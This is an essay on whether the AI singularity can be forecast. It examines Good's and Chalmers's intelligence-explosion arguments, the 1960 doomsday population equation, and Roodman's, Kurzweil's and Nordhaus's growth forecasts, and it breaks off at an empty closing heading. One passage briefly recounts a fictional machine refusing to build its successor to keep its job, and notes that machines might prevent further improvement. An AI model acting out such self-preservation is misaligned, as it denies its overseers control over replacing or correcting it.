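# Is the AI singularity a theoretical point or a forecastable event?

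## What “singularity” means and what makes an event forecastable

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so rapid, usually because artificial intelligence helps to build better artificial intelligence, that human affairs cannot continue as before. The mathematician John von Neumann used the word in roughly this way in the 1950s. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied it to machine intelligence in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in a 2005 book. The term came to cover several distinct claims. Someone can expect AI to surpass its designers within months without expecting infinite growth, and an economist can expect growth to triple without expecting either.

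### Four senses of the word

In mathematics, a singularity is a date at which a modelled quantity goes to infinity. On a graph it appears as a vertical asymptote, a line that the curve approaches but never touches. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone who works on such models expects a real quantity to become infinite. Growth would reach some limit first, as it does when an animal population runs out of room. The date is still informative, though mostly about the model, because something the equation leaves out must begin to matter before then.

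A different sense goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who predicted in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that machines cleverer than people would design machines cleverer still. He called the result an “intelligence explosion”. The phrase now usually means an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, whether or not anything becomes infinite. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

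*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) uses “singularity” to mean a limit on prediction. Once minds greater than human drive progress, Vinge wrote, “our models must be discarded and a new reality rules”. He took the image partly from von Neumann, who had spoken of “some essential singularity in the history of the race”. But he thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

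In the economic sense, a singularity is a sharp and lasting rise in the growth rate of output, like those that followed the adoption of agriculture and, much later, the Industrial Revolution. It does not require a superhuman mind. This sense is linked to the mathematical one through the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 work, which Ord describes. Kremer found that over the last million years population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size, and his equations for that pattern produce a curve with a vertical asymptote.

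The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats Good's intelligence explosion as the core meaning of the term. He places it between a loose sense (ever faster change with unpredictable consequences) and a very strict one (speed and intelligence both going to infinity). Of the three, it is the one with an explicit argument behind it.

### Good's argument and the premise it leaves out

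Good stated his case in a few lines. As premises and a conclusion it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would “unquestionably” be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

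The last step does not follow. Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with a series in which one machine improves on its maker by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but the improvements compound to only about 21% above the starting point, even if the series never ends.

Chalmers supplies the missing assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In other words, each improvement must make the next one, of the same relative size, at least as easy to reach. His full argument has three premises. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that people or machines will soon extend it beyond the most intelligent human. The third is that the resulting system will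 soon lead to one as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The third premise contains Good's reasoning, and Chalmers proves it by induction. If every system can build a successor that is better by some fixed ratio, enough generations will reach any finite multiple of human ability. At 10% per generation, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations.

The induction does not specify how long 49 generations would take. To get an explosion rather than a slow climb, Chalmers adds that systems above human level would run on much faster hardware than brains do. Even then, by “soon” he means only within decades. He also offers little support for the proportionality thesis. He suggests that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. This example shows how much talent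 can matter when a field is new, but it is weak evidence about the fortieth round of improvement. Good had offered even less support. When B. V. Bowden remarked on British television that nobody needs a machine of merely human intelligence because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method, Good replied that a machine costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent, but gave no further argument.

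Machines that could design better machines also might not do so. Good knew of a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job, and he answered that it could improve itself bit by bit instead. Chalmers takes the problem more seriously. Wars or shortages might stop the sequence, but he thinks the most likely obstacle is that people or the machines themselves would lack the motive to continue or would actively prevent it. Anyone who puts a date on the explosion is therefore also forecasting what companies and governments will decide.

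The conclusion also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. One way to avoid this problem is to replace “intelligence” with a specific ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming. Which other abilities would improve along with it is then an open question.

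### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

How far the loop runs away depends on how strongly progress feeds back on itself. Ord starts from one equation, which covers the common cases. Let A be the level of some capability and let its rate of change be

dA/dt = k·Aᵖ

where k sets the initial pace and p the strength of the feedback. With p = 0 the level has no influence on the pace, and growth is linear. With p = 1 each gain speeds up the next in exact proportion, which gives exponential growth: a constant percentage per year. For any p above 1 the percentage itself keeps rising, and in this equation the curve is a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. The table gives three quantities that all start at 1 and all begin by growing 10% a year.

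| Years elapsed | Linear (p = 0) | Exponential (p = 1) | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | no finite value |

After two years, a fifth of the way to the hyperbola's singularity, the columns differ by less than most measurements of AI ability could detect. This makes the curves hard to distinguish using early data, and by the time the difference is obvious, little warning remains.

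The hyperbola's doublings take 5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25, and the full series adds up to ten years. An older argument, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion, uses the same kind of series. If computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' working time, and the researchers are programs that run on the new computers, then the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the series finishes within four years. Chalmers distinguishes this from the intelligence explosion because either could happen without the other. The distinction matters because steady 10% gains per generation produce only exponential growth if each generation takes equally long. Ord stresses that an asymptote requires the time per generation to shrink towards zero.

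### Chollet's objection and the reply

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras deep-learning library, denies that such loops accelerate in practice. “The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion”, his essay of 27 November 2017, attributes the idea to a misunderstanding of both intelligence and self-improving systems. He argues that intelligence is always tied to a particular body, environment and culture, so nobody can raise it without limit by tuning the brain alone. He also says that civilisation as a whole designs AI, rather than any single mind. Self-improving systems such as science, military empires and personal investing are already common, and he claims that bottlenecks and diminishing returns hold all of them to linear or S-shaped progress.

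In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) simulated a field with a finite stock of possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of resources. Researchers arrived one after another, and each took the best selection their resources allowed. On average, the first collected 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. He then imagined an AI that uses every discovery to speed up its research, while each discovery is worth less than the last by a fixed factor. Its rate of progress falls towards zero. With exponentially growing resources, progress can be linear, which is how he explains the history of science.

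The stagnation follows from assuming that discoveries shrink by a fixed factor. Their total is then finite however fast the AI finds them, as in the series of 10%, 5% and 2.5%. But the simulated averages don't shrink by a fixed factor, since the first drop is more than half and the second is about a fifth. Chollet also allowed that progress could be exponential at the start of the curve if there were enough big discoveries to find. If that early progress ran far past human ability, it would be an intelligence explosion in the usual sense, even if a plateau followed.

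Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the risks of advanced AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the 2017 essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He successfully rebutted Chollet's argument that the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, proves that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky pointed out that "all possible problems" includes worlds without any pattern. In the actual world, where the past resembles the future, some methods work across a far wider range of problems than others. For example, people can walk on the Moon, while octopuses cannot.

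His central example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go and in three days surpassed what human players had learned over centuries. This result refutes the general rule that one system cannot outdo the accumulated work of a civilisation. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas a new idea in machine learning may need costly experiments before anyone knows whether it works. Yudkowsky made some allowance for this, guessing that if researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster but they still had to wait for computers, progress might speed up only fiftyfold.

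MIRI cited world economic output as a counterexample to the claim that recursive systems never grow exponentially. The counterexample is good enough, but it doesn't establish Good's intelligence explosion, because exponential growth has a constant percentage rate and the world's workforce and capital were also expanding. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear. He blamed human bureaucracies, without giving evidence, and expected a single unified agent to escape the problem.

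The arguments on both sides depend on how fast discoveries get harder compared with how fast AI gets better at making them. Researchers have since tried to estimate this ratio, which they call r, for AI software.

### Two kinds of threshold

Good placed the critical point at ultraintelligence, the level of ability above which machines no longer depend on human designers. Von Neumann similarly thought that machines that build other machines have a critical size of “complication”. Below it, each machine makes something simpler than itself, and above it the process can, “if properly arranged”, become explosive. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, apply this idea to language models. They place the threshold at introspection, meaning a system's capacity to simulate and evaluate its own workings well enough to modify them. They judge that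 current models show only a partial form of it. They acknowledge that there is no single scale for a model's complexity, so they define the threshold by what a system can do and don't give it a number.

Cunningham and colleagues look instead for a critical strength of feedback. They measure feedback as an elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1%. Holding human labour and training compute fixed, they add up the effects of every route by which better algorithms help researchers and AI systems find further improvements. If the total exceeds 1, progress keeps accelerating by itself. At exactly 1 growth is exponential, and below 1 it slows. This total is the exponent p in the growth equation above. On this account, Good's conclusion may fail even if his machine exists, because ideas may get harder to find or some scarce input may limit the feedback.

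A laboratory could thus automate all of its research, pass any test of ability, and still see its progress slow. Conversely, Chalmers notes that a self-improving system could in principle begin well below human level, provided that each version builds a better one. Testing a single model can show whether it has reached a level of ability, but measuring the strength of feedback requires tracking how the pace of research changes as models improve. Even after the second threshold is crossed, elasticities change and the acceleration can end.

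### What a forecast needs

An event is forecastable in a way others can check only if the forecaster supplies four things. The first is a defined quantity, such as economic output or a score on a fixed set of tests, that two people could measure and agree on. The second is a resolution rule, which states in advance what reading, from what source and by what date, counts as the event having happened. The third is a set of observable precursors, which let people revise their view before the deadline. The fourth is a stated probability, which, unlike “might” or “soon”, lets others score the forecaster over many questions.

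Good met part of this standard, despite his paper's speculative tone. He thought it “more probable than not” that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which gives both a deadline and a probability above one half. He also mentioned some loose precursors, including striking feats by people and computers working closely together by about 1980. But he had no scale for measuring “far surpass” and no rule for deciding when a machine had done so. The century ended without any plausible candidate, so his date can be judged wrong even without such a rule. This does not affect his conditional argument, which concerns what would follow from such a machine, not when one will arrive.

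Vinge was more specific about when greater-than-human intelligence would be created, writing, “I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030.” He based the range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also listed signs to watch for: automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas would spread ever faster. If no singularity was coming, he expected hardware performance to begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work. Vinge could consistently give a date for the event while claiming that nobody can foresee what follows, because the date is only a prediction of when it will happen.

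As of December 2026, the lower end of his range has held, and the upper end is four years away. His abstract makes a bolder prediction, that within thirty years people would have “the technological means” to create superhuman intelligence. That period ended in March 2023, but it is hard to say whether the prediction failed, since the means might have existed before anyone used them. The main forecast is also hard to judge. AI systems surpass the best people in a growing list of fields but not in others, and Vinge did not specify how long the list must be. He also allowed for the event to come about through computer networks that “wake up” together with their users, or through interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman. His word “surprised” is imprecise too, since it could mean he gave a date outside his range a 5% chance or a 25% chance.

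Other early forecasts had similar gaps. Chalmers reports that Yudkowsky, in a 1996 article, predicted a singularity by 2021, partly from hardware trends, and later marked the article obsolete. Chalmers himself put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He gave a date and a probability, but judges would still have to argue over which abilities count towards his standard, a machine “at least as intelligent as an average human”.

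## The 1960 equation that put infinite population in November 2026

On 4 November 1960 the journal *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Their singularity concerned human population, not machines: they had fitted a curve to two thousand years of population data, and it went to infinity on the date in the title. Unlike Good and Vinge, who left it unclear what would count as their event, von Foerster's group chose a quantity that governments count, gave a formula for it and attached a margin of error. The day has now passed, and DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, puts the world population at about 8.3 billion.

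### How the equation works

Biologists often assume that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their number rises, and the population levels off. Von Foerster's group argued that people differ from flies because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate on a larger scale against natural hazards, so its growth rate might rise with its size. They wrote the growth rate as a constant times N^(1/k), where N is the number of people and k is a number to estimate from historical population data. For any positive k, the equation makes the population infinite at a finite date.

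They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and found the curve with the smallest squared errors:

N(t) = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year, and 2026.87 is doomsday, when the denominator reaches zero. The difference between them is the time left. The exponent k is 0.99, so close to 1 that the population roughly doubles whenever the time left halves. The numerator, 179 billion, is the population with exactly one year left. In the general growth equation that Ord uses, the feedback strength p is about 2.01. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives doubling times of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

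The exact day was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way. The decimal .87 does fall in mid-November, and in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), the economist David Roodman suspects that the group chose the date informally and then fitted the other numbers around it.

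### When the fit broke, and why

For 2020 the time left is 6.87 years, and 6.87 to the power 0.99 is 6.74. Dividing 179 billion by 6.74 gives 26.6 billion people. The actual population was about 7.8 billion, so the formula was too high by a factor of 3.4. Even with doomsday moved to mid-2032, the late end of the margin of error, and the other numbers unchanged, the formula gives about 15 billion for 2020.

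| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14.4% |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 114% |

For more than thirty years the formula predicted world population well, though it tended to underestimate it. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby's paper in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", reported that the population was above the formula's prediction. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the same for 1994, halfway between the formula's publication and its doomsday date. Soon afterwards, the actual population fell below the prediction.

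The actual growth rate had diverged from the formula's much earlier. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, as Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. The formula required 2.1% growth by 1980 and more every year after that. So the growth rate had already stopped rising while the population was still a tenth above the curve. The 1987 total seemed to confirm the formula, but anyone who compared growth rates could have seen that it would fail.

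The cause was a fall in births. Women had 4.97 children on average in the early 1950s and 2.47 in 2015–20, according to the United Nations figures that Roodman cites. He adopts the economist Oded Galor's explanation that better technology raises the demand for educated workers, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. On this account, technology first sped up population growth and then slowed it once people were rich enough. The decline in births has continued. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports that humanity is probably now having too few children to maintain its numbers in the long run.

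Von Foerster's group had discussed this possibility. They calculated that a stable population would require cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. They thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to set up a control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat". The birth rate has since roughly halved. Cohen attributes this to people choosing to have fewer children, an option he says von Foerster did not allow for.

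Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks that judging it as a failed prediction misunderstands it. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026), he describes it as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that nobody can extrapolate a system that adapts, and as a plea to limit population growth before natural limits did. The subtitle supports him, since it makes doomsday conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia. But other passages read like a real forecast. Von Foerster's group calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They could predict it to within about ten years themselves, because they had to extend the curve only 4% beyond the last data point.

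This reasoning, whether or not they meant it seriously, is where the extrapolation went wrong. The margin of error shrank from Charlemagne's time to theirs because more data made the estimates of the curve's parameters more precise. But that margin assumes the curve will continue to apply. It leaves out the chance that parents will change their behaviour, and almost nothing in the previous nineteen centuries could have revealed that they would. Extending the curve by 4% in time also meant extending it from three billion people to infinity. Even the date was less certain than it looked. A doomsday around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well, according to *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an adjustable version of the formula.

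### Kremer's explanation

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave a more exact reason for growth to accelerate than cooperation against nature, based on two assumptions. The first is that more people produce more ideas. One person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so every discovery can benefit the whole population, and technology's growth rate is proportional to population. The second, from the economist Thomas Malthus, is that population growth rapidly consumes any rise in income that technology brings, as Collins (2013) puts it in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*. Population therefore keeps pace with technology, so its growth rate is also proportional to its size, which is the 1960 equation with k equal to 1.

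Kremer tested this on a population series going back a million years. Using data up to 1960, he estimated that the growth rate rises with population to the power 1.22, compared with 1.01 in the 1960 formula. The ancient figures are uncertain, though. For the year 1, Kremer's series has 170 million people, according to Equitable Growth, while the formula gives 95 million. By 1950 the two are within 3% of each other.

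His other test is more informative because it compares separate societies instead of fitting one curve to one history. Among societies that had no contact with each other, those with larger initial populations went on to have faster technological change and population growth. This is evidence that more people produce more ideas. A different link, the Malthusian one from income to population growth, broke in the twentieth century.

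### Roodman's median date of 2047

If births are the problem, economic output may be a better quantity to track. Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, chose it because he considered it a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. His data on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, run from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The first figure is $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, calculated by multiplying 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400. The last is $73.6 trillion.

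His model includes chance. In informal terms, the growth rate of output y is

growth rate = s·yᴮ + δ + ε

The first term rises with the size of the economy, δ stands for steady influences such as depreciation, and ε is a random shock, such as a plague. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. He then simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one, the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE.

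Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible. But in the fitted model, starting from 2019, the chance that output never goes to infinity was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. Like the 1960 margin of error, these figures leave out uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure, as Roodman acknowledges.

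He also found evidence against the model. He refitted it to the data before each date and checked where the next figure fell among the simulations. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and four figures since 1990 were low. If the model were correct, the figures would have been spread evenly across the percentiles. The straight-line version of his fit, which reaches infinity in 2047, implies average growth of about 5% a year from 2000 to 2019, but output actually grew about 3.7% a year. Population showed a similar gap around 1980.

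Roodman takes the infinite output in 2047 as a sign that the model leaves something out, not as a forecast. One possible omission is the time innovations take to spread, which is also central to Ord's 2026 analysis of growth towards infinity. Roodman does conclude that another economic explosion is possible, most plausibly through AI: "It wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big." He also reads the result as a sign of instability in either direction. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse.

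Roodman takes the curve seriously because it follows from ordinary growth theory once technology and labour depend on output. Suppose that labour, capital, skills and technology each start at 1 and together produce an output of 1. Reinvesting this output raises each input to 2. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Reinvesting 4 triples each input to 6, so output rises ninefold to 36. The next round gives 1,764. Economists usually get steady growth by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates set outside the model. Roodman argues that the need for this assumption makes two centuries of fairly steady growth at least as puzzling as the long acceleration before them.

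A predicted date for infinite population or output can't be checked, because nobody expects either to happen. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson draws a checkable prediction from the model, a 50% chance that output will be growing at least 30% a year by 2043. Standard extrapolations give annual growth of about 3% or less.

### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

The best-known dates for an AI singularity come from the falling price of computing. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would reach human-level intelligence and pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person through written conversation. He set the singularity itself at 2045. He had traced the price of computation back to about 1900, through five successive technologies, and found that it fell exponentially or faster. He estimated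 that imitating the brain's functions takes about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by around 2020. He expected that by 2029 researchers would also have learned enough from scanning the brain to write the software.

Kurzweil projected that $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second in 2045. At that price, a trillion dollars of yearly spending would add 10³⁵ calculations a second, a billion times the combined capacity of ten billion human brains. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so the 2045 date depends on his choice of a billion as the threshold. His figures imply a tenfold gain about every two and a half years between 2020 and 2045, so a threshold of a million would have given 2037 or 2038.

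As of December 2026 neither date has arrived, and Kurzweil kept both in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The 2029 forecast is easier to judge because he bet on it in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Under the bet's rules, three judges hold two-hour interviews with a computer and three people, and the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, among other conditions. Kurzweil's hardware milestone was late. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2025 for about $2,000, performs roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second at standard 32-bit precision and 3 × 10¹⁵ at its lowest precision. The software also developed differently from his forecast, since language models learn mainly from text instead of brain scans. If he wins the bet, he will have been right about the date but partly wrong about how it would happen.

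The 2045 forecast has no comparable rule. Someone could add up the world's computing capacity that year, but this wouldn't show that the machines were a billion times as intelligent as humanity.

### Whether AI could restore the link

People who still take accelerating growth seriously have a good reply to the failure of the 1960 equation. In Kremer's account, higher output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further, until rising incomes stopped leading to more births. If AI systems can do research, some of that output can go toward the chips that run them, and the feedback loop resumes without more births.

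Ord shows how this works using a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which each idea makes the next one harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, this model can't sustain even exponential progress. Ord then replaces the researchers with AI labour, which equals computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Research makes the software more efficient, so the same chips can do more research. Ord concludes that a singularity becomes possible again if this effect outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

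The reply shows that falling birth rates don't rule out another acceleration. It doesn't show that one is coming, because the size of the effect is an empirical question and AI would have to replace human researchers in nearly all of their work. Nordhaus tested for an approaching economic singularity by looking for signs of such a change in economic data.

Ord also points out that a hyperbola can be a successful model even if it fits only for a while, provided that it covers a large range of growth before it fails. The population formula stayed within about 12% of the actual figures for more than three decades after publication, but the population less than doubled in that time. A useful model of AI progress would have to hold over a much larger increase. It would also have to stay accurate despite any brake that the growth itself creates, such as the fall in births that came with prosperity.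 The obstacle Chalmers considers most likely, that people decide to prevent the next step, could be such a brake, since faster progress would give them more reason to prevent it.

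## Nordhaus's tests for an approaching economic singularity

If AI took over enough human work to make economic growth accelerate again, several economic statistics should change before growth became explosive. The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for those changes in US data. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) set the threshold at economic growth of 20% a year, which would double output in less than four years. Nordhaus tested the mechanism that would have to drive output, while Roodman extrapolated output itself. Nordhaus revised the paper in 2017, and the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* published it in 2021.

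Nordhaus started with the puzzle of why overall productivity growth did not speed up even though the cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year from 1940 to 2012. He argues that an economy can't run on information alone, because people need food and housing, and producers need workers, energy and materials. Cheap computing can transform growth only if it can replace enough of these things.

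### Why an elasticity of 1 is the threshold

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms or consumers switch between two things when their relative price changes. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using 1.25% more computing per worker, the elasticity is 1.25.

An elasticity of 1 is the threshold because spending is price times quantity. Suppose computing becomes 10% cheaper. With an elasticity of 1.25, firms use roughly 12.5% more of it, so their spending on it rises by about 2.5% relative to other inputs. With an elasticity of 0.75, they use only 7.5% more, and relative spending falls by about 2.5%. At exactly 1, relative spending stays the same. An input's share of spending determines how much its improvement adds to overall growth. As computing keeps improving, each further improvement therefore adds less to growth if the elasticity is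 below 1, and more if it is above 1, because computing gradually comes to dominate spending.

Nordhaus applied this first to consumers, who in his example choose between information and handicrafts. If the elasticity is above 1, spending shifts towards information and total consumption grows faster, but never faster than the information sector. In the 2017 revision of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus accepted that consumer demand alone cannot produce a singularity.

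Production has no such ceiling, because the economy also makes the computers that it uses as inputs. In his model, output comes from labour and “information capital”, meaning computers, software and the like:

growth of output = α × (h + growth of capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Here α is capital's share of income and h is the yearly improvement in the technology. With an elasticity of 1, α is constant and growth settles at a steady rate. Below 1, α shrinks towards zero and output per person eventually stops growing. Above 1, α approaches 1 and labour drops out of the equation. Growth then approaches

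h + s × (output / capital) − δ

where s is the share of output that people save and δ is depreciation. The ratio of output to capital itself rises at the rate h, so the growth rate climbs without limit. Output is still finite on every date, unlike in the 1960 population equation, so this isn't a singularity in the mathematical sense.

Nordhaus simulated the model with constant labour, a 10% yearly improvement in information capital and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth “goes off the charts” after about 70 years. By year 80 wages are growing 200% a year, even though nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog reply to the 2015 paper, points out that the rate of innovation is constant in this simulation, so growth accelerates only through reinvestment in ever better capital. The simulation omits Good's mechanism, in which machines speed up the design of machines,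 and adding it would make the explosion happen sooner.

The timing also depends heavily on the elasticity. Raising capital's share from 40% to 80% multiplies the ratio of capital income to labour income by six. Under the standard formula, effective capital per worker has to grow 7,776-fold to achieve this if the elasticity is 1.25, but only 36-fold if it is 2.

### The seven tests

The 2015 paper contains one test of demand and six of supply. Multifactor productivity, in the second row, is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain.

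| Test | What a singularity requires | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer demand | Spending shifts towards goods whose relative prices fall | Across up to 90 categories since 1929, spending shares tended to rise where prices rose | Negative |
| Multifactor productivity | Growth speeds up | 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, with a slight downward trend | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Up about 0.2 points a year since 1990 and 0.4–0.5 since 2000 | Positive |
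| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls ever faster | Fell 1.4% a year in 1960–90, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and 0.5% in 2000–12 | Negative |
| Capital relative to output, adjusted for quality | Rises rapidly | Fell 0.5%, 1.2% and 0.2% a year in the same periods | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Information equipment: 1.8% in 1960, 4.5% in 1990, 3.7% in 2012. Intellectual property: 2.8%, 4.6%, 6.4% | Positive |
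| Real hourly pay in private business | Growth speeds up | 2.3% a year in 1960–90, 2.6% in 1990–2000, 1.5% in 2000–13 | Negative |

For the two positive tests, Nordhaus asked when the trend would reach a critical level. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share passes 80%. If the share kept rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% in 2100, plus or minus 20 years, so the earliest date he allowed was 2080. His summary table instead gives 100 years, plus or minus 20, which puts the earliest date at 2095 if counted from 2015. He found that information capital would take more than a century to reach its critical level. Information equipment and intellectual property together made up about 10% of capital in 2012, and at their average growth rate since 1960 they would reach 80% around 2150.

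Nordhaus concluded that “the Singularity is not near”, but called this conclusion tentative and hoped that others would rerun the tests periodically. The published version has the same horizon of 100 years or more, according to the summary in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

The verdict is weaker than a score of five to two suggests. Most of the tests are based on the consequences of one model, so they can all fail together if that model is wrong about how an acceleration would begin. The extrapolation also assumes that the trend in capital's share will stop steepening, although its slope roughly doubled between the two starting dates in his data. Nordhaus himself called the projection “primitive” and gave no probability. In a forum discussion titled *Are we approaching the singularity?*, readers of the paper couldn't agree on what chance he would give a singularity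 before 2100. One took the tests as real evidence and put the chance at probably below 50% on economic grounds alone, but still saw a meaningful chance of one soon. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* finds that economic considerations give no good reason to dismiss explosive growth this century.

### What the elasticity estimates can settle

In 2015 Nordhaus tested for symptoms of a high elasticity without measuring it. In 2017 he added the elasticity itself as a test and judged the result ambiguous. The published estimates he reviewed for capital and labour ranged from 0.7 in US manufacturing to about 1.25. His own estimate for 1948–2014 was 1.08 if technical progress favoured neither input, and 0.66 if it steadily favoured one of them. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold of 1, and the data do not show which assumption is right.

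The evidence was more favourable to a singularity for information capital alone. The elasticity for information-processing equipment was about 1.6 from 1929 to 2015, but only 0.7 after 2000, when computers kept getting cheaper while their share of capital fell.

All these figures measure how far firms could replace workers with older technology such as calculators, databases and spreadsheets, so they provide little evidence about software that can do a whole job. Nordhaus illustrated the difference with pilots: going from two to one doubles the output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the limit altogether. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models a related idea. At any given level of automation, capital and labour may complement each other (an elasticity below 1). But as firms accumulate data and capital, they automate more tasks, until capital dominates production and output can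 go to infinity in finite time. If this model is right, an economy could fail the elasticity test for decades and still be heading for a singularity.

The other new test concerned measurement. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, had argued that official statistics miss much of the value of digital products. Nordhaus replied that businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002, so any hidden improvement should show up as higher productivity in the industries that use it, such as airlines. He found no broad acceleration there between 1987 and 2014. This is a good answer for business use, but his calculation for consumers contains an arithmetic error. He assumed that statisticians understated productivity growth in the information technology consumers bought, which came to about 2.5% of GDP, by as much as 10 percentage points a year. He put the effect on the whole economy at 0.025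 points a year, but 2.5% of 10 points is 0.25 points. The corrected figure is large compared with multifactor productivity growth of about 1%. It still wouldn't turn a negative test positive, because a constant understatement lowers measured growth but doesn't hide an acceleration.

### The indicators in late 2026

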